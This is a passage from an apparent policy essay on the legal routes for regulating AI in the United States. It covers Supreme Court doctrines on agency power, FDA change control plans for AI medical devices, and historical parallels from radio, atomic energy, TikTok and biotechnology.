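| Case | Words in the statute | Power the executive claimed |
|---|---|---|
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" | A vaccine mandate covering 84 million Americans |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | A nationwide move away from coal |
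| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" rules on student aid | Cancelling $430 billion of student debt |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | "regulate" importation | Tariffs of any size on any country |

The executive lost all four cases. It won a fifth, *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), in which the Court allowed the health department to require vaccination for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take federal health money. The requirement was new, but the department had long set health and safety conditions for those facilities.

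It is less clear when the doctrine applies. Only three justices relied on it in the tariff case, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) recounts. Max Sarinsky, a lawyer at New York University who had filed a brief in the case, counted the votes in Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*. He concludes that at least five justices, and probably six, would apply the doctrine only if a claimed power is all of these:

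- **Unheralded:** no earlier official found it in the statute.
- **Transformative:** it would change the agency's role.
- **Vastly significant** for the economy and politics.

His total includes Kagan, Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor, who doubt that the doctrine should exist, so he partly inferred it from their silence. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would instead apply the doctrine to any domestic action of major significance, but not to foreign affairs. An AI agency should therefore expect the doctrine to come up in any large case and prepare to show that its rule resembles something it has done before.

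The doctrine's defenders argue that it protects Congress, because once a court reads an old statute as granting a huge power, the president can veto any bill to take that power back. Critics answer that the doctrine lets judges set aside broad language that Congress enacted deliberately, and that Congress can't predict every problem. AI complicates both arguments because it is the kind of unexpected development that broad statutes are written to cover, but is also important enough that legislators would expect to vote on it.

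### Did Congress give the agency a principle to follow?

Even a clear grant of authority to an agency can be unconstitutional if Congress gives away its lawmaking power. Under the nondelegation doctrine, the statute must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court restated this test as having two parts: the statute has to tell the agency what policy to follow, and it has to set limits on the agency's power.

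That 2025 case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate with help from a private company. According to SCOTUSblog, a federal appeals court had called the payments a "misbegotten tax" because Congress had not set a rate and the FCC relied on the private company to calculate one. The challengers asked the Supreme Court to replace the intelligible-principle test with a stricter one.

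The Supreme Court upheld the fund by six votes to three. Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance. The statute described who should benefit and what kinds of service the fund could support, and it limited the FCC to raising what was "sufficient" for that purpose. The private company's advice did not bind the FCC, so the government still made the decision (SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*).

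Challengers almost never win by arguing that Congress has delegated too much power. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. One of those statutes let President Franklin Roosevelt approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries, with almost no guidance on what was fair. Four justices showed interest in reviving the nondelegation doctrine in 2019, but no majority has done so.

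The Constitution therefore leaves Congress a lot of room to delegate decisions about AI. Courts would very likely uphold a statute telling an agency to license models "in order to prevent large-scale loss of life or damage to critical infrastructure". They would be more likely to strike down one that told the president to "regulate AI in the national interest". But they have upheld standards almost as loose, such as the "public convenience, interest, or necessity" that the FCC has long considered when granting broadcast licenses.

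### Did the agency follow the Administrative Procedure Act?

The fourth test comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 rather than the Constitution, and an agency can fail it even with a valid statute behind its rule. The Act normally requires an agency to take public comments and explain its final rule. A court can strike down the rule if it is "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion".

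The standard example is a case about airbags. In 1981 the federal highway safety agency scrapped a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts, reasoning that manufacturers would choose belts and drivers would detach them. In 1983 the Supreme Court threw out that decision because the agency had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The agency could change its policy, but it had to consider the alternatives and give reasons that fit the evidence.

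An agency that set a computing threshold for AI models would face the same demand. Some commenters would argue that efficient training makes computing power a poor measure of danger, and others would propose testing what the models can do. The agency could still choose 10^26, because judges defer on technical choices, but it would have to answer these comments. It would have to answer comments again if a new administration wanted to abolish the threshold. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, but repealing a rule usually takes months or years, and opponents can challenge the repeal in court.

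An agency may skip the comment period for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts read that exception narrowly. Rules involving military or foreign affairs functions are also exempt, which could cover some rules about AI in defense.

### How the president came to control independent agencies

For most of the past century, Congress could choose how much control the president had over an agency. The departments of Commerce and Defense answer directly to him. Commissions known as independent agencies, such as the FTC and the FCC, had several members who served long, fixed terms with some protection against dismissal, and the law usually limited how many could come from one party.

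President Donald Trump reduced this distance with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, signed on February 18, 2025. Since 1981, presidents had required ordinary agencies to send important draft rules to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, before publishing them. The order extended that review to independent agencies, though not to the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates. It also required executive-branch employees to follow the president's and attorney general's readings of the law. Those readings don't bind judges, and since *Loper Bright* judges need not defer to them.

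The following month Trump fired both Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By statute, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, with a strong precedent in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in 1935 that Roosevelt could not fire an FTC commissioner over policy.

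In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, and that the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises the president's power. The FTC does these things under about 80 statutes.

The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding its governors' protection from being fired without cause because of the central bank's distinct history. An AI regulator could not easily claim the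 same history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls *Cook* a narrow ruling about the administration's failure to let a governor argue her case before Trump fired her.

### Is a delegation to an agency now a delegation to the president?

In practice, the president has always controlled many agency decisions about AI, because he can fire the officials who make them. These include the commerce secretary, who handles export licenses, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The change in the president's removal power matters for the independent commissions, including the FCC and the FTC, which Trump assigned tasks in his December 2025 order on state AI laws.

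The argument for presidential control is that voters know whom to punish for a bad AI rule if the president answers for everything the executive branch does. They cannot remove an FTC commissioner, and few could name one. Roberts called the president's accountability to voters the premise of the American system. He also doubted that independence had ever kept politics out of agencies, since protecting an agency from the president tends to expose it more to Congress. He supported that point by quoting a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who was on the other side of the case.

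Sotomayor's dissent, which Kagan and Jackson joined, accepted that accountability to the president matters but argued that it has to be weighed against other values. Commissioners whom the president can fire at will have a reason to favor his friends and pursue his enemies. The party limits also stop working, because a president can fire the members from the other party. By June 2026 the five-seat FTC had two members, both Republicans. Sotomayor also thought the old system was accountable enough. Presidents chose the FTC's chair and influenced its budget, and its priorities had shifted visibly from one administration to the next.

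Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the result. Congress may have given the commissions such wide powers only because it thought presidents could not use them, and now a president can use them together. He wrote that a company might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution by a third as well. He also warned that the veto makes such powers much harder for Congress to take back than to grant. He wants courts to apply the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more strictly, so that less lawmaking power reaches the president.

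The blame argument seems strongest for big, visible choices, such as whether to license frontier models at all, because voters can notice them and form a view. It is much weaker for a decision to investigate one AI company but not its rival, which few voters will hear about and hardly any will consider on election day. Favoritism is most likely in that kind of decision, so Sotomayor's concern carries more weight there.

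It still matters whether Congress delegates a power to an agency or to the president, because the Administrative Procedure Act binds agencies but not the president personally. If Congress gives a power to "the President", as it did in the Defense Production Act, he can use it without a comment period or a reasoned explanation. If it gives the same power to "the Secretary" or "the Commission", he can pressure and fire officials, but the agency still has to publish a proposal, answer the comments and defend its reasons in court. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's authority to impose general procedures like these. Congress could go further and require a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before a commission acts, though this would slow it somewhat.

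The president now largely controls an agency's priorities, while the statute and the courts still limit what the agency can do and how.

### A delegation that fits AI: change plans for medical devices

Congress has already written one small delegation that suits AI well. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease can count as a medical device, and many devices need the FDA's permission before sale. Manufacturers normally have to go back to the FDA before making a significant change. This requirement works for a hip implant but works badly for software that a company could improve every few months by retraining it on new scans.

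The FDA had been looking for a way around this since at least 2019, when it proposed reviewing planned changes in advance. In February 2020 it authorized AI software that guides users through heart ultrasounds, along with a plan for future changes to the software. The FDA also tested a scheme for vetting software companies as well as their products, but reported in September 2022 that such an approach would need new legislation.

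In December 2022 Congress put the narrower idea into law as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets the health secretary, acting through the FDA, approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make any change consistent with the plan without a new application. The device must be safe and effective without the changes, and a device that was cleared because it resembled an older one must remain substantially equivalent to it. The FDA may require warnings on the label, performance standards for the changes, and notice if the device doesn't work as intended.

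In December 2024 the FDA published final guidance on how to use the section for AI. It recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Take a hypothetical program that flags possible strokes on brain scans:

1. The company tells the FDA that it intends to retrain the program on scans from more hospitals.
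2. It commits to testing each new version on scans it has kept out of training, and to releasing the version only if it catches at least 95% of strokes and raises no more false alarms than before.
3. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original program, and can ask for a higher bar.
4. A new version that catches 96% and meets the other conditions can go out without another application. One that catches 94% cannot go out under the plan.
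5. If the company wants the program to look for brain tumors as well, it has a new use and will generally have to return to the FDA.

This delegation would do well on all four tests. Section 515C covers the matter directly, although it never mentions AI. The FDA routinely reviews devices, so a court would see nothing unheralded or transformative. Congress supplied a principle, "safe and effective", which the FDA has applied to devices since 1976. On procedure, the FDA invited comments on its draft guidance. A company whose application was denied could still argue in court that the decision was arbitrary.

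The FDA checks the method once and then relies on the manufacturer to apply it honestly, so a weak test in the plan could let through many flawed updates. A president could also push the FDA to approve plans too readily, because he can fire its commissioner at will. But he could not lawfully tell it to approve a device that is unsafe without the planned changes, because Congress required by statute that the device be safe without them.

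Section 515C succeeds partly because it delegates little. Congress had already decided that medical devices need permission, and the section only gave the FDA a better way to handle updates. Congress had not decided whether AI models in general need permission.

### The licensing example as an FTC rule

Suppose the FTC tried to make that decision itself by adopting a rule that releasing a frontier model without a federal license is an "unfair" practice, and a developer sued.

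The FTC would have a real argument based on the text of its statute, which lets it write rules that define unfair practices and include requirements "for the purpose of preventing" them. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Releasing a model that helps criminals empty bank accounts might qualify.

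But the license would apply to every frontier model, including the harmless ones, and the FTC would have trouble showing that releasing a safe model injures anybody. The FTC may also propose such a rule only if it has reason to think the unfair practice is prevalent, which is harder to establish when the worst harms haven't happened yet. And when Congress wants an agency to license something, it normally says so in the statute, as it did for broadcasters. A court that read the statute without deferring to the FTC would probably rule against it at this first step.

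The major questions doctrine would further weaken the FTC's case. The FTC has policed business conduct since 1914 without deciding in advance who may release software, so the power is unheralded. The rule would be transformative because it would turn the agency from an enforcer into a gatekeeper, and it would control the main products of one of the country's most important industries. Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett would look for clear authorization and not find it. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito made allowances for foreign affairs in the tariff case but would have no such reason here, which brings the votes against the rule to six. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson might read the statute more generously, but they read the tariff statute narrowly without relying on the doctrine.

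The FTC would do better on the last two tests, if its rule passed the earlier ones. Its statute requires it to weigh injuries against benefits, a more definite principle than others the Court has accepted. The FTC could also follow the required procedure, although it is slower than most agencies' and includes a chance for an informal hearing. Following that procedure would not make a rule valid if the statute doesn't authorize it.

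A recent case suggests how courts would respond. In 2024 the FTC tried to ban nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A federal judge in Texas struck down the ban before it took effect, holding that the FTC lacked the authority to issue it, and the FTC dropped its appeal in 2025. The FTC had relied on a different section of its statute, but the ban targeted a familiar kind of business practice, and requiring a license for AI models would be a bigger step.

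Agencies' general powers are still useful. The FTC, which has long policed false advertising, could bring a case against a developer that advertised safety tests it never ran. The FDA can already require a developer to get permission before marketing a frontier model for diagnosing disease. But these powers apply only to particular claims or uses, so a developer that makes no false promises and sells a general-purpose model can release it without asking permission.

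## Radio, atomic energy and TikTok: technologies for which Congress passed a law

In each of the three cases below, the executive branch acted first on a new technology, using powers that Congress had granted for something else. Those powers proved insufficient, and Congress later passed a law for the technology itself. Radio resembles AI because a private industry quickly outgrew an old law, atomic energy because it has both military and civilian uses, and TikTok because it is software with a huge number of users.

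### Radio: a license the secretary could not refuse

The Radio Act of 1912 made it a crime to send radio signals across state lines without a license from the secretary of commerce. Congress passed it four months after the *Titanic* sank, with ships' telegraphs in mind. Interference was rare at first because there were more frequencies than stations needed. The First World War sped up the development of radio, and in the early 1920s stations broadcasting speech and music began to interfere with each other.

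Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, argued for a stronger law in "The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation", an article in the magazine Radio Broadcast. Meanwhile, he held four conferences with the industry between 1922 and 1925 and used their recommendations to divide up wavelengths and broadcasting hours. The 1912 Act gave him little authority to do this, but most stations complied because they wanted a clear signal. He told the 1924 conference that his powers were "inadequate" and that no legislation could keep pace with invention, according to proceedings published by the U.S. Department of Commerce.

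Stations that lost out had less reason to cooperate. Hoover refused a license to the Intercity Radio Company, a telegraph business in New York, because he could not find a wavelength where it would not interfere with others. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that he had to license anyone who met the conditions in the statute, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. He could still keep stations apart by choosing their wavelengths.

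He lost that too in a case about Zenith, a Chicago radio manufacturer. Its license let it broadcast on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast at other hours and on another wavelength, and the government prosecuted the company.

In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Zenith admitted the facts but won the case. District Judge James Wilkerson held that Congress had written the regulations for radio into the Radio Act of 1912 and had not let Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover add more. If the Act did let Hoover divide time between Zenith and General Electric, Wilkerson asked, what standard had Congress given him? That question is central to the nondelegation doctrine, and Wilkerson read the Act narrowly partly to avoid striking it down. He also relied on the rule that conduct is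 not a crime unless a statute plainly covers it.

The two rulings differed on wavelengths. On July 8, 1926, Acting Attorney General William Donovan resolved the question against Hoover, advising that the secretary could not control a station's frequency, power or hours. The next day Hoover gave up trying to regulate radio and asked the stations to regulate themselves.

According to Justice Felix Frankfurter's 1943 Supreme Court opinion, almost 200 new radio stations went on the air between July 1926 and February 1927. They used whatever frequencies they liked, while existing stations switched frequencies and raised their power. "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," he wrote. President Calvin Coolidge appealed to Congress for a law in December 1926. Congress passed a stopgap within days and the Radio Act on February 23, 1927.

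The new law created a five-member Federal Radio Commission that could refuse licenses, assign frequencies and limit stations' hours. The commission had to judge applications by the loose public-interest standard that the FCC later applied. This standard at least partly answered Wilkerson's question. Congress also barred the commission from censoring programs. When the commission started, Congress had provided no money for it and the Senate had not confirmed all its members. It lost two of them within a year. In 1934 Congress replaced it with the FCC.

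A statute may not have been the only way to end the interference. In November 1926 an Illinois court protected a Chicago station's wavelength from a newcomer, much as it would have protected property. The economist Thomas Hazlett argues that courts were on their way to solving the problem, and that Congress stepped in because politicians and large broadcasters preferred political control of the airwaves. He may be right about some people's motives, but one local ruling is weak evidence that judges could have coordinated hundreds of stations whose signals crossed state lines.

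The Radio Act of 1912 required radio operators to have a license, but it gave the secretary of commerce and labor no grounds for refusing one and little power to attach conditions. An AI statute that required developers to get a license without saying when an agency may refuse one could leave that agency with the same problem.

The 1912 Act did give the president one strong power. Every license had to allow the president to close the station, or let the government use it, "in time of war or public peril or disaster", with compensation for the owner. Congress could write a similar clause for AI, so that a president who wanted to hold back a dangerous model for a few weeks would not have to rely on Article II alone.

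The comparison between radio and AI has limits. Radio frequencies are scarce, and two stations on the same frequency can ruin each other's signal, whereas one company's AI model does not stop a rival's from working. Listeners could also hear the interference in 1926. The public would not necessarily notice if a model helped someone plan a cyberattack, so a failure of AI policy could go undetected for longer. Many broadcasters also wanted regulation because a license protected their signal. An AI developer would gain less from a license, unless the license kept competitors out.

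### Atomic energy: civilian control and a powerful committee

The United States built the atomic bomb without a law that mentioned it. President Franklin Roosevelt approved the work in secret, and from 1942 the Army ran it as the Manhattan Project. The project cost about $2 billion, and a few congressional leaders helped hide much of that in military budgets. When Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending began asking about the project in 1943, the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter.

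This arrangement depended on war powers and secrecy, neither of which could last long after the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. The War Department drafted a peacetime bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced that October. According to the Nuclear Museum, the May-Johnson bill would have given the government, and possibly the military, complete control over further development. It would have put a part-time commission in charge and allowed military officers to serve on it.

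This time the resistance came largely from scientists who had built the bomb, not from a court. Many of them wanted to exchange research freely again now that the war was over. They lobbied Congress and the press, and some legislators joined them. Truman, by then president, withdrew his support for the earlier bill, according to a history from Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. On December 20, 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in control.

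On the Army's side, General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, thought McMahon's bill was too weak on security and objected to civilians having custody of the weapons. His argument about security gained force in February 1946, when news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic secrets. Congress tightened the bill's secrecy provisions but kept civilian control. The Senate passed it on June 1 and the House on July 20, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946.

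The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor, and nearly all the plants that could make it. The president kept the power to decide when the armed forces received weapons. To oversee the commission, Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine members from each chamber. The commission had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed", which gave its members a legal claim to information most of Congress had lacked during the war.

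The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) states in its findings that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined", so Congress expected to revise the law. Secrecy led to one early mistake. The Act cut off the sharing of atomic information with Britain, although Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in 1943 to share it. Most members of Congress had never heard of the agreement. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such act if senators had seen the agreement.

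Congress made the largest revision eight years later. President Dwight Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 on August 30 to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy (Fenton, 2023, *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*). Companies could now build and own reactors if the commission licensed them, though the government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel for another decade. The change gave the commission two conflicting jobs, helping the nuclear industry grow and deciding whether each plant was safe.

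Congress's own committee had a similar conflict. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. It handled all atomic legislation for both chambers, and few other members of Congress knew enough to challenge it. Critics complained that the committee's members had become the industry's allies. The members pressed the commission to build reactors faster, and in 1957 they sponsored a law capping the industry's liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, of which the government would cover $500 million.

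The committee did police the commission when it felt deceived, but it was much less willing to ask whether the country should be building so many reactors. In 1956 the commission allowed construction of a reactor near Detroit despite its safety advisers' doubts and withheld their report. The committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, protested. The 1957 law that capped liability also required the commission to publish its advisers' reports on reactors and to hold hearings on license applications.

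In 1971 a federal appeals court found that the Atomic Energy Commission's rules made "a mockery" of a new environmental law, which the joint committee had not written. Congress abolished the commission after 28 years in the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 (Buck 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*). The act gave research to one new agency and licensing to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress dissolved the joint committee in 1977.

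The history of atomic energy is a better guide to organizing AI policy than to controlling AI itself. It supports separating the officials who promote AI from those who license it. It also suggests that a specialist committee needs rivals in Congress, since years of dealing with one industry can make experts protective of it. But a committee of generalists would depend on companies and agencies to explain what the models can do.

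The physical controls used for atomic energy would work less well for AI. Making bomb material took enormous plants and rare ores that the government could guard. A trained model is much harder to guard, although the large clusters of chips used to train it are easier to find. The government also knew more about atomic energy in 1946 than anyone else in the country, because it had paid for nearly all of the work. Private companies build frontier models, so an AI agency would have to start by getting information from the businesses it regulates.

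### TikTok: an emergency order fails and a statute succeeds

In August 2020, when TikTok had more than 100 million American users, Trump issued two orders against the app and its Chinese developer, ByteDance. The first, Executive Order 13942, relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and told the commerce secretary to specify which transactions with ByteDance would be banned. The second, issued eight days later under a law on foreign investment, ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations. Trump said China could obtain Americans' data and use the app for propaganda.

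The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, imposed prohibitions on companies that did business with TikTok rather than on its users. Starting September 27, he barred app stores from distributing or updating the app. Starting November 12, he barred other companies from hosting it, speeding up delivery of its videos, carrying its internet traffic under direct contracts, or building its code into their own software. Together, these five prohibitions would have shut the app down in the United States.

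None of the five bans took effect. A judge in Washington blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to start. On October 30 a court in Pennsylvania blocked all five in a suit by TikTok users, and in December the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia did the same in the company's own suit, *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020).

The cases depended on two exceptions that Congress had written into IEEPA. The president may not use the law to regulate, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of "informational materials" such as films and photographs. The government argued that it was regulating business contracts, and that users' messages did have value because TikTok made money from them. Judge Carl Nichols rejected both arguments. The government's own documents listed videos, images and propaganda among the things it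 wanted to control, so it was regulating them indirectly. Telephone companies also profit from carrying calls, which Congress had clearly meant to protect, so the exception would protect almost nothing if a carrier's profit counted as a transfer of value.

No court ruled on the order to sell. Joe Biden's administration asked for time to review it, and ByteDance negotiated with officials through 2021 and 2022 over safeguards that would let it keep the app. The officials decided the safeguards it offered were not enough, and the talks stalled.

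Congress then provided the legal authority that the 2020 order had lacked. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Biden signed in April 2024, names ByteDance and TikTok. It forbids other companies to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States unless a sale ends Chinese control. The ban would start after 270 days, on January 19, 2025. A president could extend that date once, by no more than 90 days, after certifying to Congress that there was progress toward a sale. A sale counts only if the president determines that it ends foreign control and rules out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that picks videos.

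TikTok challenged the law as a violation of free speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025, a week after hearing arguments. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but used intermediate rather than strict scrutiny, because the concern about data was unrelated to what people said on TikTok. They also deferred to Congress's prediction that China might use the data, even without proof that it had. They noted the "striking bipartisan support" for the law, which had won votes of 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

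The 2020 and 2025 rulings answered different questions, so they don't simply show that courts trust Congress more than presidents. Nichols asked whether IEEPA allowed the ban and did not need to decide whether it violated free speech. Congress could remove the obstacle in IEEPA by passing a new statute, but that statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who doubted parts of the Court's reasoning, voted to uphold the law in 2025 partly because officials had first spent years exploring milder remedies.

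TikTok is the closest of the three cases to AI because it is a privately owned software service that carries speech and collects data. The justices acknowledged they were dealing with "new technologies with transformative capabilities" and deliberately kept their ruling narrow. The ruling depended on foreign control of TikTok, so it would provide little legal support for a law licensing American developers.

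The Act's general provisions might not cover a Chinese chatbot. They let a president designate other apps, after public notice and a report to Congress, if a foreign adversary controls the company and the app threatens national security. But the app must also have more than a million monthly users and let them generate, share and view content. A chatbot that answers each user privately may not qualify, although an AI video app where people post their creations probably would.

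### A valid law that two presidents did not enforce

The deadline fell on Biden's last full day in office, and he said he would leave enforcement to his successor. TikTok was offline for some hours around the deadline. On January 20 Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020 and now wanted to save it, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He did not use the extension Congress had provided, which required a sale in progress. He issued four more such orders, the last of which ran to January 23, 2026.

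The companies that served TikTok needed more than a promise of delay, because the penalties were enormous. An app store could owe up to $5,000 for each user who got or updated the app through it. In theory:

- $5,000 × 170 million users = $850 billion.

In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi tried to reassure Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, writing that they had "committed no violation" of the Act. The U.S. Department of Justice later released the letters in *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025). In those to Apple and Google, she also irrevocably gave up any claims the government might have had against them for the period the letters covered. She reasoned that a sudden shutdown of TikTok would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the Act should not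 be read to infringe on those duties.

Presidents have wide discretion over enforcement. No administration can pursue every violation, and courts rarely let outsiders challenge a decision not to sue. Barack Obama deferred the deportation of many immigrants who had arrived illegally as children, but his administration said it could revoke the deferrals and did not claim that they made anyone's presence lawful. Bondi went further by telling companies that doing what the statute forbids was not a violation, a contrast the ABA Journal drew from a New York Times report on the letters.

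Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, argues that on this theory a president could set aside any statute inconvenient for foreign policy. He points out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that the Act is too clear about extensions to allow another one. He seems right on both points. Under the Youngstown categories Trump was acting against Congress's will, and the Court's 2015 passport ruling concerned only the recognition of foreign governments. Rozenshtein also doubts that Bondi's promises would bind a later administration.

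Trump's defenders can point out that Congress had wanted a sale more than a ban, and that a sale closed on January 22, 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX together took 45% of a new US venture, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the Act treats a company as foreign-controlled. An abrupt ban would have cut off 170 million users and might have ended the negotiations with Beijing.

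It is less clear whether the sale satisfies the rest of the Act. The venture controls data protection, algorithm security and content moderation, but TikTok's global business still runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported. That looks like some kind of operational relationship. But Congress left the judgment to the president, and Trump had already approved the plan in September 2025.

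The TikTok sale closed 368 days after the statute's deadline, a delay more than four times as long as the longest extension the law allowed. No court ordered the Justice Department to enforce the law in the meantime. Congress could have held hearings, attached conditions to the department's budget or amended the Act, but most members who had voted for the law did little to defend it, and many may have been relieved that the app stayed up.

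A statute therefore authorizes the executive to act but doesn't guarantee that it will. The problem was worse for TikTok because only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so one official's decision was enough to suspend enforcement. The 1927 radio law also depended on federal officials, but if the commission had refused to assign frequencies, stations suffering interference would soon have complained. Few people would have the same direct reason to complain if an administration stopped enforcing an AI licensing requirement.

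Suppose Congress passed the licensing law in the example and a later president opposed it. The president could tell developers to release models without licenses and promise not to sue. Some developers might still apply, since the government generally has five years to seek civil penalties and the next president might enforce the law. But if a developer released a model without a license and people downloaded the weights, a new administration could fine the developer but couldn't retrieve the copies.

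## Genetic engineering, stem cells and encryption: technologies steered by the executive

Congress eventually wrote laws for radio, atomic energy and TikTok, but it never passed a comprehensive law on genetic engineering, stem cells or encryption. Presidents and agencies made most of the policy on those three technologies, and supporters of presidential control over AI can fairly cite them. But in each case the executive already had some legal power over the people it wanted to influence, and the reach of its policy depended on that power. It paid for their research, an old statute covered their products, or they needed its permission to export.

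### The NIH guidelines: safety rules as a condition of a grant

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines that prohibited a few kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one.

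NIH had no general power to regulate laboratories. Its original guidelines bound only the recombinant DNA research it supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other agencies then agreed to require the same of researchers they funded, and could enforce the guidelines through that funding. In 1978 NIH extended the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH money for some of it. Martin Cline, a professor in Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval. A company spending its own money could legally ignore the guidelines, though most companies followed them voluntarily.

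Congress considered closing this gap. Members introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Most people involved agreed that private laboratories should meet NIH's standards. They disagreed about who would enforce those standards and whether cities could be stricter, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, had been when it temporarily halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT. Meanwhile, scientists lobbied against the bills, new evidence suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared, and none of the bills became law.

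By 1978 officials had concluded that the guidelines were stricter than necessary, and NIH relaxed them. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into law, relaxing them would have required a new law. The guidelines are therefore good evidence for letting an agency set early safety standards while nobody knows how large the risk is. They are weaker evidence that voluntary compliance is enough for private companies, because no serious accident or defiant company tested it.

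### The Coordinated Framework: new products under old statutes

By the mid-1980s companies wanted to sell genetically engineered products and plant engineered crops outdoors. President Ronald Reagan approved a plan for regulating them, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published as the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). The White House statement called it a "comprehensive regulatory policy" (Reagan Library, 1986). The framework divided the products among three agencies according to the statutes they already enforced, but it gave the agencies no new powers.

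A current example is a corn plant from the seed company Pioneer, which engineered it to make a protein that protects it from certain caterpillars:

- The Agriculture Department considers whether the plant could harm other plants.
- The EPA regulates the protein as a pesticide.
- The FDA oversees the safety of the corn as food and animal feed, and runs a voluntary consultation for developers.

The division suited finished products better than experiments. The lawyer Fogleman (1987) objected in *Regulating Science* that Congress had designed these laws for technological end products, not scientific research. In 1989 ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, recommended that the president and Congress survey how agencies were regulating biotechnology under existing statutes.

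Under the framework, the Agriculture Department regulated engineered plants through statutes on "plant pests", organisms that injure plants. Corn is not a plant pest, but developers usually inserted new genes using a bacterium that causes tumors in plants. Under rules the department issued in 1987, a plant made with material from a pest could count as a pest itself. The rules covered most engineered plants of the time, for a reason that had little to do with how dangerous the plants were.

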